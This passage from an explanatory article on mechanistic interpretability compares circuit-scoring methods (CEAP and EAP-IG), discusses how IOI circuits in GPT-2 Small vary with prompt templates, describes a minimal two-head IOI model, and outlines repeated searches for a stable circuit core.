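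Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path and by 1 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. CEAP gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is the actual effect. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

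Even with better scoring, the circuit found still depends on the prompt's wording. In one study of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written with different sentence templates. The templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also differed between templates, and training models to be sparse did not clearly solve the problem.

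The researchers conclude that it may be infeasible to find a single circuit that covers every way of expressing a task. The low overlap is a reason for caution about assuming that one exists, but Bayat Makou and colleagues' results show why low overlap alone does not establish separate mechanisms. Running circuits from one group on the other group's prompts would give more direct evidence.

The same circuit's faithfulness can also vary between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats most of this variation as harmless, because the worst scores tend to occur where the full model's response is small. If the model's response is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.06, the circuit scores 300%, although the two differ by only 0.04.

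According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families that correspond to sentence templates. The pattern held in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. A name mover head could also keep its general role across templates while carrying different internal signals. Finding the same head in two circuits therefore doesn't establish that it does exactly the same thing in both.

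In an earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion about reuse. They added sentences to IOI prompts so that the correct name appeared two or three times, which should make the simple rule of discarding repeated names fail. The circuits they found for these prompts reused every component of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, with 92% and 85% of connections in common.

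The original circuit itself did surprisingly well on the new prompts, but it wasn't faithful to the model:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to their test, which cut off every route outside the circuit. The duplicate-token heads then received information only from the second mention of the wrong name, so the circuit suppressed that name even though both names were repeated. In the full model, these heads also received information about the repeated correct name. Preserving only selected routes is a stricter test than preserving whole heads, but it can still make a circuit behave differently from the full model.

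### The two-head IOI model

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads, but a model trained only on IOI can do the task with two. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers without MLP blocks or normalisation layers on a symbolic version of the task. The vocabulary contained six names and two markers, which gave 60 possible sequences.

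A model with one head in one layer learned that the answer was one of the two names, but gave each a probability of about 50%. A second head in the same layer raised accuracy to 100%. If the correct name is Mary and the repeated name is John, the heads' main contributions are roughly

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary.

The first head attends to both names in the opening clause and adds them. The second uses the repeated name to favour the other name. This division isn't exact, because the second head's output also contains some of the sum. The model saw all 60 sequences during training, so its perfect score shows that two heads can represent the rule, but not that they can apply it to new names or sentences.

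Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, which performed similarly using a different mechanism. In the preprint, Adhikari (2025) attributes this to the first layer changing the second layer's queries and values, whereas the published abstract emphasises queries and keys. In both descriptions, the second head depends on the first, while the two heads in the one-layer model work in parallel.

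The two-head result doesn't show that 24 of the heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit are unnecessary. A circuit search can only select from the heads a model already has, and there may be none that perform either of the functions Adhikari's heads learned. GPT-2 Small was trained on varied text, where names occur in many positions and induction heads have many other uses. Adhikari argues that learning many tasks at once may make each task's circuit more complicated, but did not test this by training models on increasing numbers of tasks.

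Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for using as few heads as possible, so the model can keep backup heads and several heads that contribute to the same step. Even within GPT-2 Small, the smallest set that solves a task may leave out heads that the full model normally uses, as Wang and colleagues' 13-head IOI circuit does. Searching for a minimum circuit can show how few heads are enough, but it doesn't necessarily identify all the heads the model uses.

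### Finding a stable core

Even when a model has many minimal circuits, they may all share some components. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as the units shared by every minimal sufficient circuit. In the example where A and B can replace each other but both need C, the necessary circuit is C. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, it is empty because v₁ is sufficient alone and so is the pair of v₂ and v₄. Whether a useful necessary circuit exists therefore depends on the model and task.

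There is some evidence for a single minimal circuit in Pythia. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the strict core, even though the core's connections alone gave poor accuracy. The main copying heads were more stable than the exact connections around them, which is encouraging for methods that look only for heads.

Repeated searches can help identify such a core:

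1. Draw several independent samples of prompts, including different wordings if the circuit is meant to cover them.
2. Run the same search on each sample, with the settings fixed in advance, since the choice of thresholds can change a circuit considerably.
3. Count how often each head or connection appears, and keep those found in most runs.
4. Test the resulting set on new prompts from every condition, and check that the model fails without it.

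Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Majority voting across runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. Requiring a component to appear in every run is too strict when components can replace one another. For example, if A and B are interchangeable and three runs return {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, C}, the intersection contains only C, while a majority vote keeps A and C, which can do the task.

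Voting also fails if three heads can perform the same step and each run selects a different one, because a majority vote then discards all three. Researchers could check for this by adding the discarded heads back one at a time to see whether any restores performance. They would then report a stable core and a group of alternatives instead of a single list. This could be especially useful for learned gates, which often select different heads when the random seed changes.

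Repeating vanilla or contrastive pruning on different samples of prompts would show how much each ranking depends on the sample, but the runs could agree on a wrong ranking. For example, contrastive pruning could give the previous-token head in the induction task a low score in every run, and a majority vote would not correct the mistake.
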